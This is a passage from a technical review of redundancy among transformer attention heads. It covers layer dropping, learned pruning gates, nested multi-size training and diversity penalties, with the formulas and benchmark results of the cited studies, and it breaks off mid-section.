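| A and B in different layers | 2 × 0.16 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 2.0 = 0.112 |

When training drops whole layers, a backup head in the same layer gives no protection, because it is always dropped with the original. Layer dropping also doesn't affect how heads within a layer should divide their work, so it creates no pressure for them to become more or less alike.

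As with single units, a dormant backup for head A has to be in a later layer than A, so a backup in an earlier layer has to contribute all the time. LayerDrop removes A's layer in one training step out of five, so it could favour dormant backups of the kind found in GPT-2-small.

As with XOR, a computation that needs two parts is harder to protect from layer dropping. If one head relies on another in an earlier layer, a complete backup needs two more heads, in two more layers and in the same order.

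### Tolerance without layer dropping

Residual networks can still work without some of their layers even if training never dropped any. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10 without stochastic depth and then deleted blocks one at a time. Deleting a block noticeably reduced accuracy only if it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. In VGG, an older type of network without residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

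Their explanation is that information can pass through each block or around it. A network with *n* blocks therefore has 2ⁿ routes from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them. With 10 blocks deleted, 2⁴⁴ routes remained and the error was about 20%.

These 2ⁿ routes all share the same 54 blocks, so they are not independent copies. Deleting a block closes every route through it and removes anything that only that block computed. If accuracy stays the same, the block may have been unnecessary. Researchers therefore need to compare the model with one trained normally before crediting layer dropping for its tolerance of deletions. Transformers require the same comparison, because the Hydra effect appeared in a model trained without any dropout.

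### Choosing which layers to remove

A network with *N* layers and a drop rate of *p* uses *N*(1 − *p*) layers on average during training. To prepare it for pruning to *r* layers, Fan and colleagues set this average equal to *r*, which gives

$$p = 1 - \frac{r}{N}$$

For a 16-layer model that will keep 8 layers, the rule gives a rate of 0.5, but the models tolerated more pruning than the rule implies. Fan and colleagues used a rate of 0.2 in nearly all their experiments and recommend 0.5 only for very small final models.

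The rule matches the average number of layers, but the particular set of layers matters too. At a rate of 0.2, a 16-layer model trains with eight or fewer layers in about 0.7% of steps. It trains with one specific set of eight about once in 2.3 million steps, so the set kept after pruning may never have occurred during training. Still, pruning a 16-layer language model to 8 layers gave a perplexity of 20.78 on held-out Wikipedia text, and further training improved this only to 20.56. The model had learned to work with missing layers in general, including in combinations that did not occur during training.

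Fan and colleagues compared three ways to choose the layers:

- remove every other layer
- try many combinations on held-out data and keep the best
- learn a separate drop rate for each layer, with a fixed average, and keep the layers that score highest

The second and third methods were only slightly better than the first. Removing consecutive layers was harmful, especially when they made up the first or last half of the model. The first layers process the input and the last ones prepare the prediction, so a model needs both groups to complete the task. Removing every other layer keeps some layers from both groups. It also suits a model in which neighbouring layers do similar work, because the layers on either side of each removed layer remain.

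### Effects on accuracy and pruning

LayerDrop also improved models that kept all their layers. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens, it lowered the perplexity of a 16-layer model from 18.7 to 18.3. A 40-layer model reached 17.7. On English–German translation, BLEU rose from 29.3 to 29.6 with six encoder layers and reached 30.2 with twelve. Without LayerDrop, training with twelve encoder layers diverged, meaning the loss grew uncontrollably. The gain from the deeper encoder therefore partly reflects more stable training, which other methods, such as better starting weights, can also provide.

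Dropping layers during training improved the scores of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, by at most 0.3 percentage points on four language tests. With more pretraining data, the improvement mostly stayed about as small or disappeared.

The pruning results are strongest for text generation tasks. On these tasks, Fan and colleagues removed layers from models trained with layer dropping, without retraining them. The pruned models did better than small models trained from scratch, while models trained without layer dropping performed poorly once they lost layers.

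They also pruned a 12-layer RoBERTa to six and three layers. The table compares the pruned models with RoBERTa models trained at those sizes and with DistilBERT, a small model trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (distillation). The scores measure how well each model judges whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and whether a review is positive (SST-2).

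| Model | Layers | MNLI | MRPC | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 85.5 | 92.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained small | 6 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| RoBERTa, LayerDrop and pruning | 6 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained small | 3 | 78.1 | 79.4 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| RoBERTa, LayerDrop and pruning | 3 | 78.6 | 75.1 | 86.0 | 90.5 |

The pruned model was best on two of the four tests at six layers, and at three layers it did clearly worse on MRPC. This is a good result for a method that trains one model instead of several, but it provides little evidence about spare heads. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned each pruned RoBERTa on the test's training data, so the remaining heads could have learned new functions. They also don't report how an ordinary RoBERTa would have done after the same pruning and fine-tuning.

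On WikiText-103, dropping heads alone gave worse results than dropping layers, and dropping both combined some of the benefits.

### One model for many depths

Wang, Xiao and Zhu (2020), in *Training Flexible Depth Model by Multi-Task Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, object that LayerDrop prepares a model for too many sub-networks. A stack of *D* layers has 2ᴰ of them, but a user runs only a few. For example, there are 20 ways to keep three layers of a six-layer model, and LayerDrop spreads training over all of them even though the user needs only one.

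In one study, researchers chose 24 combinations of encoder and decoder depth in advance, assigned a fixed set of layers to each, and trained all 24 together. Within each set, they kept the layers far apart because adjacent layers extract similar features. The full German–English model had 12 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers. For the baseline, they trained a separate model for each combination.

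| Encoder and decoder layers | Separate models (BLEU) | LayerDrop | Fixed sub-networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 31.54 | −3.04 | −0.09 |
| 6 and 3 | 35.23 | +0.41 | +0.61 |
| 12 and 6 | 35.74 | +0.49 | +0.48 |

LayerDrop did well when the model kept many of its layers but poorly after severe pruning. The comparison was fair to LayerDrop because all three methods required the same amount of training. Even after severe pruning, LayerDrop did far better than an ordinary model that had not been prepared for it, which scored only 0.14 BLEU when cut to one encoder and one decoder layer.

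Training with fixed sub-networks does less to encourage redundancy. A layer that belongs to every sub-network is never dropped, so no other layer has to duplicate its function. Important computation can then concentrate in that layer, much as nested training can concentrate it in the heads that are always kept. The resulting model can be easy to prune because its removable layers matter less, even if none of its heads are interchangeable.

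The accuracy gain from layer dropping overlaps with the gains from other kinds of dropout. In UniDrop, Wu and colleagues combined LayerDrop in the decoder with extra ordinary dropout and random removal of input words. Across eight translation tasks, LayerDrop alone raised the average score by 0.44 BLEU. All three methods together raised it by 1.52, and the other two without LayerDrop raised it by 1.35. LayerDrop added only 0.17 to the other two, which suggests that it improves accuracy mostly by preventing the same overfitting they do.

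### Layer dropping in large language models

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, brought layer dropping to the Llama models. Their aim was early exit, in which a model stops at an intermediate layer and predicts the next token from there. The drop rate rises with depth:

$$p_l = p_{\max}\left(2^{\,l/(L-1)} - 1\right), \qquad l = 0,\dots,L-1$$

Training never drops the first layer, and it drops the last with probability *p*ₘₐₓ, usually 0.1 or 0.2. It also adds a loss for the predictions the model would make if it stopped at each earlier layer.

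Under LayerDrop's uniform rate, a head's function can be protected only if a head in another layer duplicates it. When the rate rises with depth, the function can also move to an earlier layer, which training drops less often or not at all. Elhoushi and colleagues intended this shift because they wanted the model to rely less on its later layers. The loss on early predictions also encourages it.

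Researchers continued training Llama 2 7B with layer dropping and an added loss. When they ran only the first 16 of the model's 32 layers, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.12, compared with 1,900 for the original model stopped at the same layer. With all 32 layers, perplexity stayed at about 4.3. But accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, fell from 46.0% to 43.1%, and for Llama 3 8B it fell from 66.5% to 60.5%. Much of the improvement at the middle layer probably came from the added loss. When the researchers trained a smaller model from scratch, perplexity at its middle layer rose sharply as training went on. Layer dropping reduced this rise, while the added loss prevented it.

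The largest study so far, *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026), uses layer dropping without an added loss. It covers more than 2,400 training experiments on models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The best results came from a drop rate that rose with depth and fell to zero over the course of training. In a 906-million-parameter model, this schedule reduced computation by 10% and gave a loss of 1.955, almost the same as the 1.953 without dropping. With a rate that rose over time, the loss was 2.014. DropHead showed the opposite pattern in translation, where a rate that only fell brought no gain. The translation model passed over its data many times, so dropout late in training was more likely to help.

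For the larger models, the researchers skipped every other layer after training, without any adjustment.

| Parameters | Highest drop rate | Loss, all layers | Loss, half the layers | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0 | 1.849 | 4.260 | 2.411 |
| 1.8 billion | 0.6 | 1.836 | 2.282 | 0.446 |
| 3.9 billion | 0 | 1.732 | 6.446 | 4.714 |
| 3.9 billion | 0.8 | 1.745 | 2.129 | 0.384 |
| 8.2 billion | 0.99 | 1.663 | 1.991 | 0.328 |

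Layer dropping made a very large difference here, and the effect lasted even though the drop rate had reached zero by the end of training. Still, the remaining layers couldn't fully compensate for the skipped ones. With half its layers, the 3.9-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than an ordinary 503-million-parameter model, which had a loss of 2.110.

The pattern of dropping also determined which kinds of layer removal a model could tolerate. In some runs, Elhoushi and colleagues dropped only every other layer during training. They attribute this pattern to LayerDrop, but Fan and colleagues describe it only as a way to prune. For the same reduction in computation, these models tolerated skipped layers better than models whose drop rate rose with depth, but they showed no gain when stopped early. Training may have concentrated the important computation in the layers that were never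 dropped. Removing those layers instead would test this.

### Do these models have spare heads?

These studies measured loss, accuracy and speed after removing whole layers. None of them compared the attention patterns of heads or looked for backup heads. *Don't Drop Dropout* leaves open whether dropping heads would make models similarly resilient.

A small rise in loss when half the layers are skipped doesn't show that layer dropping created backup heads. The model may instead have come to need the skipped heads less, and skipping layers also removes MLPs. The head-by-head comparison suggested for the Pythia models could distinguish between these explanations. The 3.9-billion-parameter pair would be a good choice for it because the two models have nearly the same loss when intact. If layer dropping creates backup heads, the model trained with it should have more of them in later layers than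 the ordinary model. If it only shifts computation to earlier layers, ablating early heads should harm performance more than in the ordinary model, and few later heads should compensate.

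## Can training gather the work into a few heads?

Dropout prepares a model for many different removals by switching off heads or layers at random, while pruning-aware training prepares it for only one. The model learns which heads to keep while it learns the task, or while it relearns the task after ordinary training, and the remaining heads can take over work from the removed ones. This can greatly reduce the number of heads. BERT kept most of its accuracy on one task with 12 of its 144 heads. It is less clear whether the remaining heads overlap less or there are just fewer of them.

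### A gate that can close completely

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, so it needs a loss that changes smoothly, but the number of heads in use jumps by one whenever a head is removed. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) avoided this problem by making each gate random and penalising the probability that it is open. They applied the method to neurons, and Voita and colleagues later applied it to heads.

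The gate follows what Louizos and colleagues call a Hard Concrete distribution. To sample it, draw a number *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad g = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big)$$

The sigmoid function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts log *α*, which makes the gate more or less likely to open. The constant *β* controls how strongly the values cluster near the two ends. The constants *γ* and *ζ*, for example −0.1 and 1.1, stretch the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and the last step sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The gate can therefore be exactly 0, with a probability that changes smoothly with log *α*.

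The penalty is the expected number of open gates, multiplied by a strength *λ*:

$$\lambda\sum_h P(g_h \neq 0) = \lambda\sum_h \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_h - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

For a gate with *β* = 0.5 and log *α* = 0, if *u* is 0.6, then *s* is 0.69 and the gate is 0.73. If *u* is 0.1, then *s* is 0.012, which stretches to −0.085, so the gate is 0. The table shows the same gate at three values of log *α*, with the earlier penalty of 0.15 per head. The last column gives the fixed value that Louizos and colleagues use after training.

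| log *α* | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Penalty | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 86% | 1% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0 | 23% | 23% | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4% | 69% | 0.14 | 0.96 |

The penalty for an open gate is the same whether its head writes a large vector or a small one. If the penalty depended on the gate's size, training could easily lower it without changing the head's contribution, by halving the gate and doubling the head's output weights.

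Until a gate settles near open or closed, it works like head dropout. At log *α* = 0 it removes its head from 23% of training batches, which pushes other heads to learn the same work. This pressure fades as the gates settle. In the translation models, nearly every gate ended up almost certainly open or closed, although the penalty doesn't favor fully open gates. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which makes intermediate values unreliable. After training they could treat each gate as 0 or 1 and run an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

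A later version for language models, in *Layer-wise Pruning of Transformer Attention Heads for Efficient Language Modeling* (2021), also rescales the layer's output, as DropHead does. With rescaling, removing duplicate heads does especially little harm. If four heads each write the same vector and one gate closes, rescaling multiplies the other three by 4/3, so the layer's output stays the same.

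### Which heads survived in translation

Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained English–Russian model, added gates to its 48 encoder heads and continued training with the penalty. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that it couldn't take over functions from the encoder. Changing *λ* changed how many heads remained. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, this method produced the 10-head encoder that lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

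Before pruning, the researchers identified three functions among the most important heads. Positional heads nearly always attend most to the word just before or after. Syntactic heads link words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject, more accurately than a guess based on the usual distance between them. One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

The subtitle model still had all of these functions when only 17 heads remained. Several heads in the full models had tracked the same grammatical relation, so some of the removed heads may have been duplicates. With even fewer heads, functions began to "drift" to other heads. For example, some positional heads also started to track grammatical relations.

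These heads changed through further training, whereas backup heads compensate immediately. The change shows that the encoder could learn to do the same work with fewer heads, but not that the original model contained spare heads.

Voita and colleagues also put gates on all 144 heads in the model's encoder and decoder. They then trained models from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models. The full model scored 29.6 BLEU on WMT, and the table lists each smaller model's difference from that score.

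| Heads kept in the whole model | Heads kept in the encoder | BLEU change, pruned | BLEU change, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 14 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| 58 | 12 | −0.24 | −0.65 |
| 36 | 8 | −0.54 | −1.04 |
| 26 | 5 | −0.70 | −1.19 |

The model could lose almost half its heads, including 34 of the 48 in the encoder, with no loss in translation quality. Small models trained from scratch scored up to 0.5 BLEU lower than pruned models of the same shape. On subtitles, the gap was 0.43 BLEU for the smallest pair of models, which had 28 heads each.

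Extra heads may help a model learn even if it doesn't need them afterwards. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when there are only a few from the start. But the pruned models had already trained to convergence before pruning began, so part of their advantage over models that started with few heads may come from additional training. Starting with all the heads was also not enough to match pruning a trained model. In preliminary experiments, using the pruning gates from the start of training gave scores 0.2–0.6 BLEU lower than adding them to a trained model.

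*Plug-in, Trainable Gate for Streamlining Arbitrary Neural Networks* (2019) describes a different trainable gate with a similar result. The gate kept 38% of a translation model's heads, and the model's score fell by 0.18 BLEU.

### Choosing the number of heads in advance

The penalty strength *λ* controls the number of heads only indirectly. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) used these gates on BERT in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*. Raising *λ* from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads from 30 to 11, but sometimes a higher *λ* left more heads. They never kept more than 117 of the 144 heads, however small they made *λ*.

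Their own method keeps exactly *K* heads. Each head has a learned score *w*. At each training step the method adds random noise to every score and selects the *K* highest. Since a hard selection has no useful gradient, it uses a gradual version that runs in *K* rounds:

$$g_h^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(r_h^{(k)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(r_j^{(k)}/\tau)}, \qquad r_h^{(k+1)} = r_h^{(k)} + \log\big(1-g_h^{(k)}\big)$$

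Here $r_h^{(1)}$ is head *h*'s score plus noise. Each round divides one unit of gate among the heads, with most going to those with the highest scores. If a head receives 0.9 in one round, its score drops by 2.3 for the next, so another head is likely to receive the largest share. A head's final gate is its total over all rounds, and the gates add up to *K*.

The temperature *τ* falls during training, which pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. In a run that kept 12 of BERT's heads, the selection stopped changing after about 14,000 steps, and the rest of training improved the model with those heads. Without the falling temperature, the selection never stopped changing.

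Li and colleagues compared methods that prune BERT while it trains on a task with methods that prune it afterwards. The task was MNLI, which has three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. The importance scores come from Michel and colleagues' gradient-based method.

| Heads kept | Importance scores, after training | Subset pruning, after training | Hard Concrete gates, during training | Subset pruning, during training |
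|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 82.5% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| 24 | 47.5% | 70.7% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| 12 | 40.6% | 56.3% | 76.9% | 79.7% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 42.6% | 73.1% | 75.1% |

With half the heads left, the choice of pruning method makes little difference. With 24 left, subset pruning scores 11 points higher when done during training than after it. Both versions choose heads in the same way, but only pruning during training lets the model's weights adapt to the choice. BERT can therefore do this task without most of its heads if its weights can adapt, but once trained, it still depends on many of them.

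The advantage of subset pruning over gates is less certain. A simpler variant, which makes a hard selection without addressing the problem with gradients, scored higher with 11 heads (78.9%) than with 12 (73.8%), so chance can account for differences of several points. Li and colleagues also had to adjust the gates' selection by a few heads to reach the required numbers. Even so, subset pruning during training beat gates at every size from 12 heads down to 2.

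The pattern was similar in a German–English translation model with 72 heads. With 12 heads left, subset pruning during training scored 32.7 BLEU, gates scored 32.3, and subset pruning after training scored 3.8.

### Gates on a finished model

Researchers can also use gates to find dispensable heads without changing the model's weights. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used this approach to find the 729 heads that GPT-2-XL didn't need for Wikipedia text. They started with every gate open and trained only the gates, with a limit on how far the loss could rise. They kept the selection from the whole run that had the lowest perplexity relative to the full model. The search favoured selections that improved the predictions, so the fall in perplexity after so many removals is less surprising.

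If the weights are frozen during pruning, the remaining heads can't learn anything new. So if the model still works, either the removed heads were unneeded or the rest of the model could already compensate for them. We can't conclude this after joint training, because the remaining heads may have learned the missing functions during pruning.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) describes a way to sort heads by fitting two sets of gates to the same task, one with a weak push towards 1 (open) and the other with a weak push towards 0 (closed). A head that helps should stay open in both sets, and a head that interferes should stay closed in both. If a head's gate follows the push in each set, the head makes no difference to the task.

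Interchangeable heads can mislead this method. If heads A and B can do the same job, the push towards 1 leaves both gates open, while the push towards 0 may close B's gate because A is enough. B would then look irrelevant although it could replace A. Fitting the gates again with A's gate forced shut would reveal that B can take over, because B's gate should then stay open even under the push towards 0.

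### Learned masks in large language models

In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) used Hard Concrete gates to cut Llama 2 7B down to two smaller models. They put gates on layers, heads, the width of the MLPs and the width of the residual stream, and trained them together with the model's weights. Instead of a fixed penalty, they set a target for each size. For a layer that should keep *T* heads, the added loss is

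$$\lambda\Big(\sum_h g_h - T\Big) + \phi\Big(\sum_h g_h - T\Big)^2$$

Training adjusts *λ* and *φ* to make this term as large as possible, the opposite of how it adjusts the model's weights. The penalty therefore keeps growing until the layer has the target number of heads. The last column of the table gives the average score on 11 benchmarks.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Average score |
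|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 64.6 |
| Pruned to 2.7 billion parameters | 32 | 20 | 640 | 56.7 |
| Pruned to 1.3 billion parameters | 24 | 16 | 384 | 51.0 |

Xia and colleagues trained the gates on 0.4 billion tokens and then trained the pruned models on another 50 billion. The further training was essential. In a shorter test, it lowered perplexity from 10.29 right after pruning to 7.32 after 4.4 billion more tokens. Using more of the same 4.8 billion tokens to train the gates also helped. With 1.6 billion for pruning and 3.2 billion afterwards, perplexity was 8.04 right after pruning and 7.08 at the end, but training with gates is about five times slower than training without them.

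They compared their method, which keeps the same number of heads in every layer, with an earlier one that can keep different numbers in different layers. At 1.3 billion parameters, the earlier method gave a perplexity of 9.1 right after pruning, against 10.3 for the uniform layout, though the uniform model ran faster. Important heads may therefore be unevenly spread across layers, but the earlier method could also vary the width of each MLP, which may explain some or all of the difference in perplexity.

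Pruning again did better than training a small model from scratch. Pythia-1.4B, which has the same 24 layers of 16 heads, scored 48.9 after training on 300 billion tokens, while the pruned model scored 51.0. This is weaker evidence than the translation result, because Llama 2 had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens before pruning, and the two models were trained on different data.

We can't tell from the scores how many of Llama's heads were redundant, because pruning also removed layers and narrowed the rest of the model. Xia and colleagues believe that general-purpose language models have little room for redundancy, unlike models trained for one task. Even training gates for a single task doesn't always reveal much redundancy. In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024), gates for English–French translation closed only about 10% of the heads in GPTNeo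 and BLOOM, although a stronger penalty might have closed more.

Further training also makes it harder to predict which heads can be replaced. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced 36 of a model's heads, a quarter of the total, with simpler ones whose attention doesn't depend on the input. After continued training, perplexity was 26.57, compared with 26.38 for a model with ordinary attention throughout. According to the paper, a small effect from replacing one head doesn't necessarily predict the result of replacing many and training further.

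### Training small models inside a large one

A developer who needs several sizes of a model can train them all at once, with the smaller ones nested inside the largest. *MatMamba* (2024) traces the idea to nested dropout, a method from 2014 for learning features in order of importance. *MatFormer* (2023) explains how it would work for attention. The heads in each layer have a fixed order. The smallest model uses only the first few, and each larger model adds the next ones. The main MatFormer experiments nest the MLPs instead of the heads.

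Nested training encourages a different division of work among heads than dropout does. Suppose half the training steps use only head A, and the other half use both A and B.

| Arrangement | Expected rise in loss |
|---|---|
| A does all the work | 0 |
| A and B are interchangeable | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| B does all the work | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 |

A is never missing during training, so training doesn't push B to become its backup. The work moves into A, and B can add whatever improves the larger model. The larger model can then lose B safely, but it was never trained to work without A.

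*Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) applied nested training to a reasoning model with 12 billion parameters. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information between tokens without using attention. The researchers ranked its heads and other parts by the size of their activations. Small networks called routers then learned how many of each to keep in versions with 9 and 6 billion parameters. At the same time, all three sizes learned to reproduce the original model's predictions.

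After training on 110 billion tokens, the largest version averaged 77.4 on six benchmarks, the same as the original model. The 9-billion-parameter version averaged 76.0, the same as a separately compressed model of that size, and the smallest version averaged 70.6.

Training the three sizes together involved a trade-off. The largest solved 72.3% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition when each size received an equal share of the later training, and 75.8% when it received half. So the weights that are best for a smaller version alone are not quite the best for the full model.

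The successor, *Star Elastic* by Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026), nests versions with 23 and 12 billion parameters inside one with 30 billion. On the same competition, the 30-billion version solved 88.5% of the problems, the 23-billion version 85.6% and the 12-billion version 78.5%. The method again ranks the attention heads, but all three versions keep 32 heads per attention layer. The smaller versions have fewer parameters because their residual stream and MLPs are narrower.

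This doesn't mean every head was necessary. The model has only six attention layers, so removing heads would save little. Keeping those layers intact should also let one version of the model reuse the keys and values that another has already computed for a text.

### Fewer heads or less overlap?

Gates remove some redundancy. If training works as intended, a gate stays open only when closing it would raise the prediction loss by more than the penalty *λ*. So if two heads can replace each other almost perfectly, training should close the gate of one of them.

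But this constrains only the effect of removing each head on its own. Suppose that removing A or B raises the loss by 0.2 instead of 0.1, and removing both still raises it by 2.0. With a penalty of 0.15 per head, keeping both adds 0.30 to the objective and keeping one adds 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, so pruning keeps both. The pair is still strongly redundant, because the effect of removing both exceeds the sum of the single effects by 1.6. Subset pruning could also leave such pairs if *K* is larger than the task requires, because it must keep exactly *K* heads.

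Overlap among heads can also return during later training. Xia and colleagues fixed the set of heads before training on another 50 billion tokens, and no penalty during that training discouraged the remaining heads from duplicating one another. Work can also move from the heads to other parts of the model. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder fixed, but the encoder's MLPs could still change to make up for missing heads.

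Neither Voita and colleagues nor Li and colleagues removed the surviving heads in pairs. This would be easy in models this small, since an encoder with 10 heads has only 45 pairs, and researchers could even test all 1,024 combinations. A model of the same shape trained from scratch would make a good comparison. If pruning makes the surviving heads less redundant, the effect of removing two together should exceed the sum of their separate effects by less than in the original encoder.

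## Do penalties for similarity make heads do different work?

Gates reduce overlap by removing heads, while a diversity penalty keeps every head and trains them to differ. Such penalties have improved translation and speech recognition, but they have lowered accuracy in several other models. They change the quantity they target, but that quantity can be a poor guide to what heads do, since eight heads that do exactly the same thing can get a perfect score under the best-known penalty.

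### Three penalties for translation models

Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, compared heads in the same layer by their value vectors *V*, their attention weights *A* or their outputs *O*, before the output matrix combines them. With *H* heads, the three versions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{\text{values}} &= -\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{H}\cos\!\left(V^i,\,V^j\right)\\
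D_{\text{positions}} &= -\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{H}\;\sum_{s,t}A^i_{st}\,A^j_{st}\\
D_{\text{outputs}} &= -\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{H}\cos\!\left(O^i,\,O^j\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each *D* measures disagreement, and training is designed to raise it while also making the correct translation more likely. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The formula for positions multiplies two heads' attention weights for each pair of tokens, *s* and *t*, and adds up the products.

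The researchers first tried each version on the encoder of a Chinese–English model with eight heads per layer.

| Penalty on | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.13 |
| Values | 24.64 |
| Positions | 24.42 |
| Outputs | 24.78 |
| Values and outputs | 24.73 |
| Values and positions | 24.38 |
| All three | 24.60 |

Each penalty helped on its own, but no combination did better than the output penalty alone. Extending the output penalty to the decoder's attention raised the score slightly, to 24.85, but made training 12% slower than with no penalty. On English–German translation, this version raised BLEU from 27.64 to 28.51 in the smaller transformer and from 28.58 to 29.28 in the big one. The smaller model with the penalty came close to the big one without it. The gains were statistically significant, but the test covers chance differences between sentences, not between training runs.

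### Right angles or opposite directions?

Li and colleagues report disagreement as exp(*D*), which can't exceed 1.

| Penalty on | Values score | Positions score | Outputs score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.882 | 0.007 | 0.881 |
| Values | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.935 |
| Positions | 0.882 | 0.219 | 0.882 |
| Outputs | 0.989 | 0.006 | 0.997 |

They conclude from the score of 0.997 that the output penalty made the heads' outputs almost perpendicular. A calculation from the printed formula gives a different answer. The sum also pairs each head with itself, and the cosine of such a pair is always 1. With eight heads, these self-pairs contribute 8/64, or 1/8. If $\bar c$ is the average cosine between different heads, then

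$$D = -\left(\frac{1}{8} + \frac{7}{8}\,\bar c\right)$$

For heads at right angles, $\bar c$ is 0 and the score is exp(−0.125) = 0.882. Without any penalty, the score for values is also 0.882 and the score for outputs differs by only 0.001, so the heads were already at right angles on average.

A score of 0.997 implies an average cosine of −0.139 between different heads' outputs. The lowest possible average for eight vectors is −1/7, or about −0.143, which occurs when the vectors sum to zero after being scaled to equal length. The penalty therefore made the heads' outputs oppose one another.

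This assumes the code matched the printed formula. If the code left out the self-pairs, Li and colleagues' reading would be right, but then the scores for both values and outputs would be so close to exp(−1/8) only by coincidence.

Right angles are also weak evidence of specialisation, because they are common by chance. Each head's output in this model is a 64-dimensional vector, and the cosine between two random vectors of this kind averages 0, with a typical magnitude of about 0.125. *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) reports angles of 70–85° between the subspaces that different heads use for queries and keys in trained transformers. For comparison, two random 64-dimensional subspaces of BERT-base's 768-dimensional residual stream are typically about 73° apart.

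### Do the heads attend to the same places?

Without a penalty, the positions score was only 0.007, and Li and colleagues infer that almost all heads attend to the same positions. But the formula adds products over the whole sentence instead of averaging them, so the score depends on the sentence's length and on how sharply each head focuses. The printed formula gives these results for eight heads and a 40-token sentence.

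| Attention at each position | *D* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every head attends equally to all tokens | −1 | 0.368 |
| Each head attends to one token, and all eight tokens differ | −5 | 0.007 |
| All heads attend to the same single token | −40 | almost 0 |

Li and colleagues took their score as a sign of agreement, but eight heads that never attend to the same token would get the same score. Eight identical heads that attend to every token would get a much higher one, so the score can't support their conclusion.

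The highest possible score for attention within a sentence is 0.368, so the model's score of 0.219 with the positions penalty is quite high. Heads could reach that score by spreading their attention more evenly, even if they all did so in the same way.

### Different vectors, same function

Cosines between heads' outputs have a further problem. Each head's output *r* passes through its own block of the output matrix, and for any invertible matrix *M*,

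$$W_O^h\,r^h = \left(W_O^h M^{-1}\right)\left(M r^h\right)$$

A model can therefore rotate or flip a head's output and use the output matrix to reverse the change, so the head still writes the same vector to the residual stream.

If all eight heads in a layer are exact copies, their score is exp(−1), or 0.37. Reversing the signs of the value weights and output weights in four of them raises the score to 1, because those four outputs then point the opposite way from the other four before they reach the output matrix. But the layer still computes what it did before, and any head can still replace any other. The published scores don't show whether anything like this happened in the translation models.

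To avoid this problem, researchers can multiply each head's value and output matrices together, because the product doesn't change when a model flips both. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares heads in this way, using a cosine for matrices:

$$\cos(W^1,W^2) = \frac{\sum_{k,l}W^1_{kl}W^2_{kl}}{\lVert W^1\rVert_F\,\lVert W^2\rVert_F}$$

The paper also compares the subspaces heads read from separately from those they write to, since two heads may use the same subspaces but connect inputs to outputs differently. It finds that parts of the value and output weights with one specialised role are spread across several heads. If heads share a function, penalising similarity between whole heads could interfere with it.

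A penalty may also improve a model without giving its heads different functions. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) treats heads as noisy estimates that the layer combines. If each of *H* estimates has variance *σ*² and any two have correlation *ρ*, their average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{H}\big(1+(H-1)\rho\big)$$

If each head's error has variance *σ*², the average of eight heads has an error variance of 0.125*σ*² when their errors are uncorrelated and 0.56*σ*² when the correlation is 0.5. The paper proves that a bound on the error is lowest when different heads' key matrices are orthogonal, and presents this as an explanation of specialisation. However, averaging also reduces error when all heads estimate the same thing but make different mistakes, and such heads could still replace one another.

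### Heads as samples that repel

An, Lyu and colleagues (2020), in *Repulsive Attention*, change how the heads' parameters move during training. They treat each head as a sample from a distribution of good parameters, and use a method from Bayesian statistics that keeps samples from gathering in one place. The update for head *i* out of *M* is

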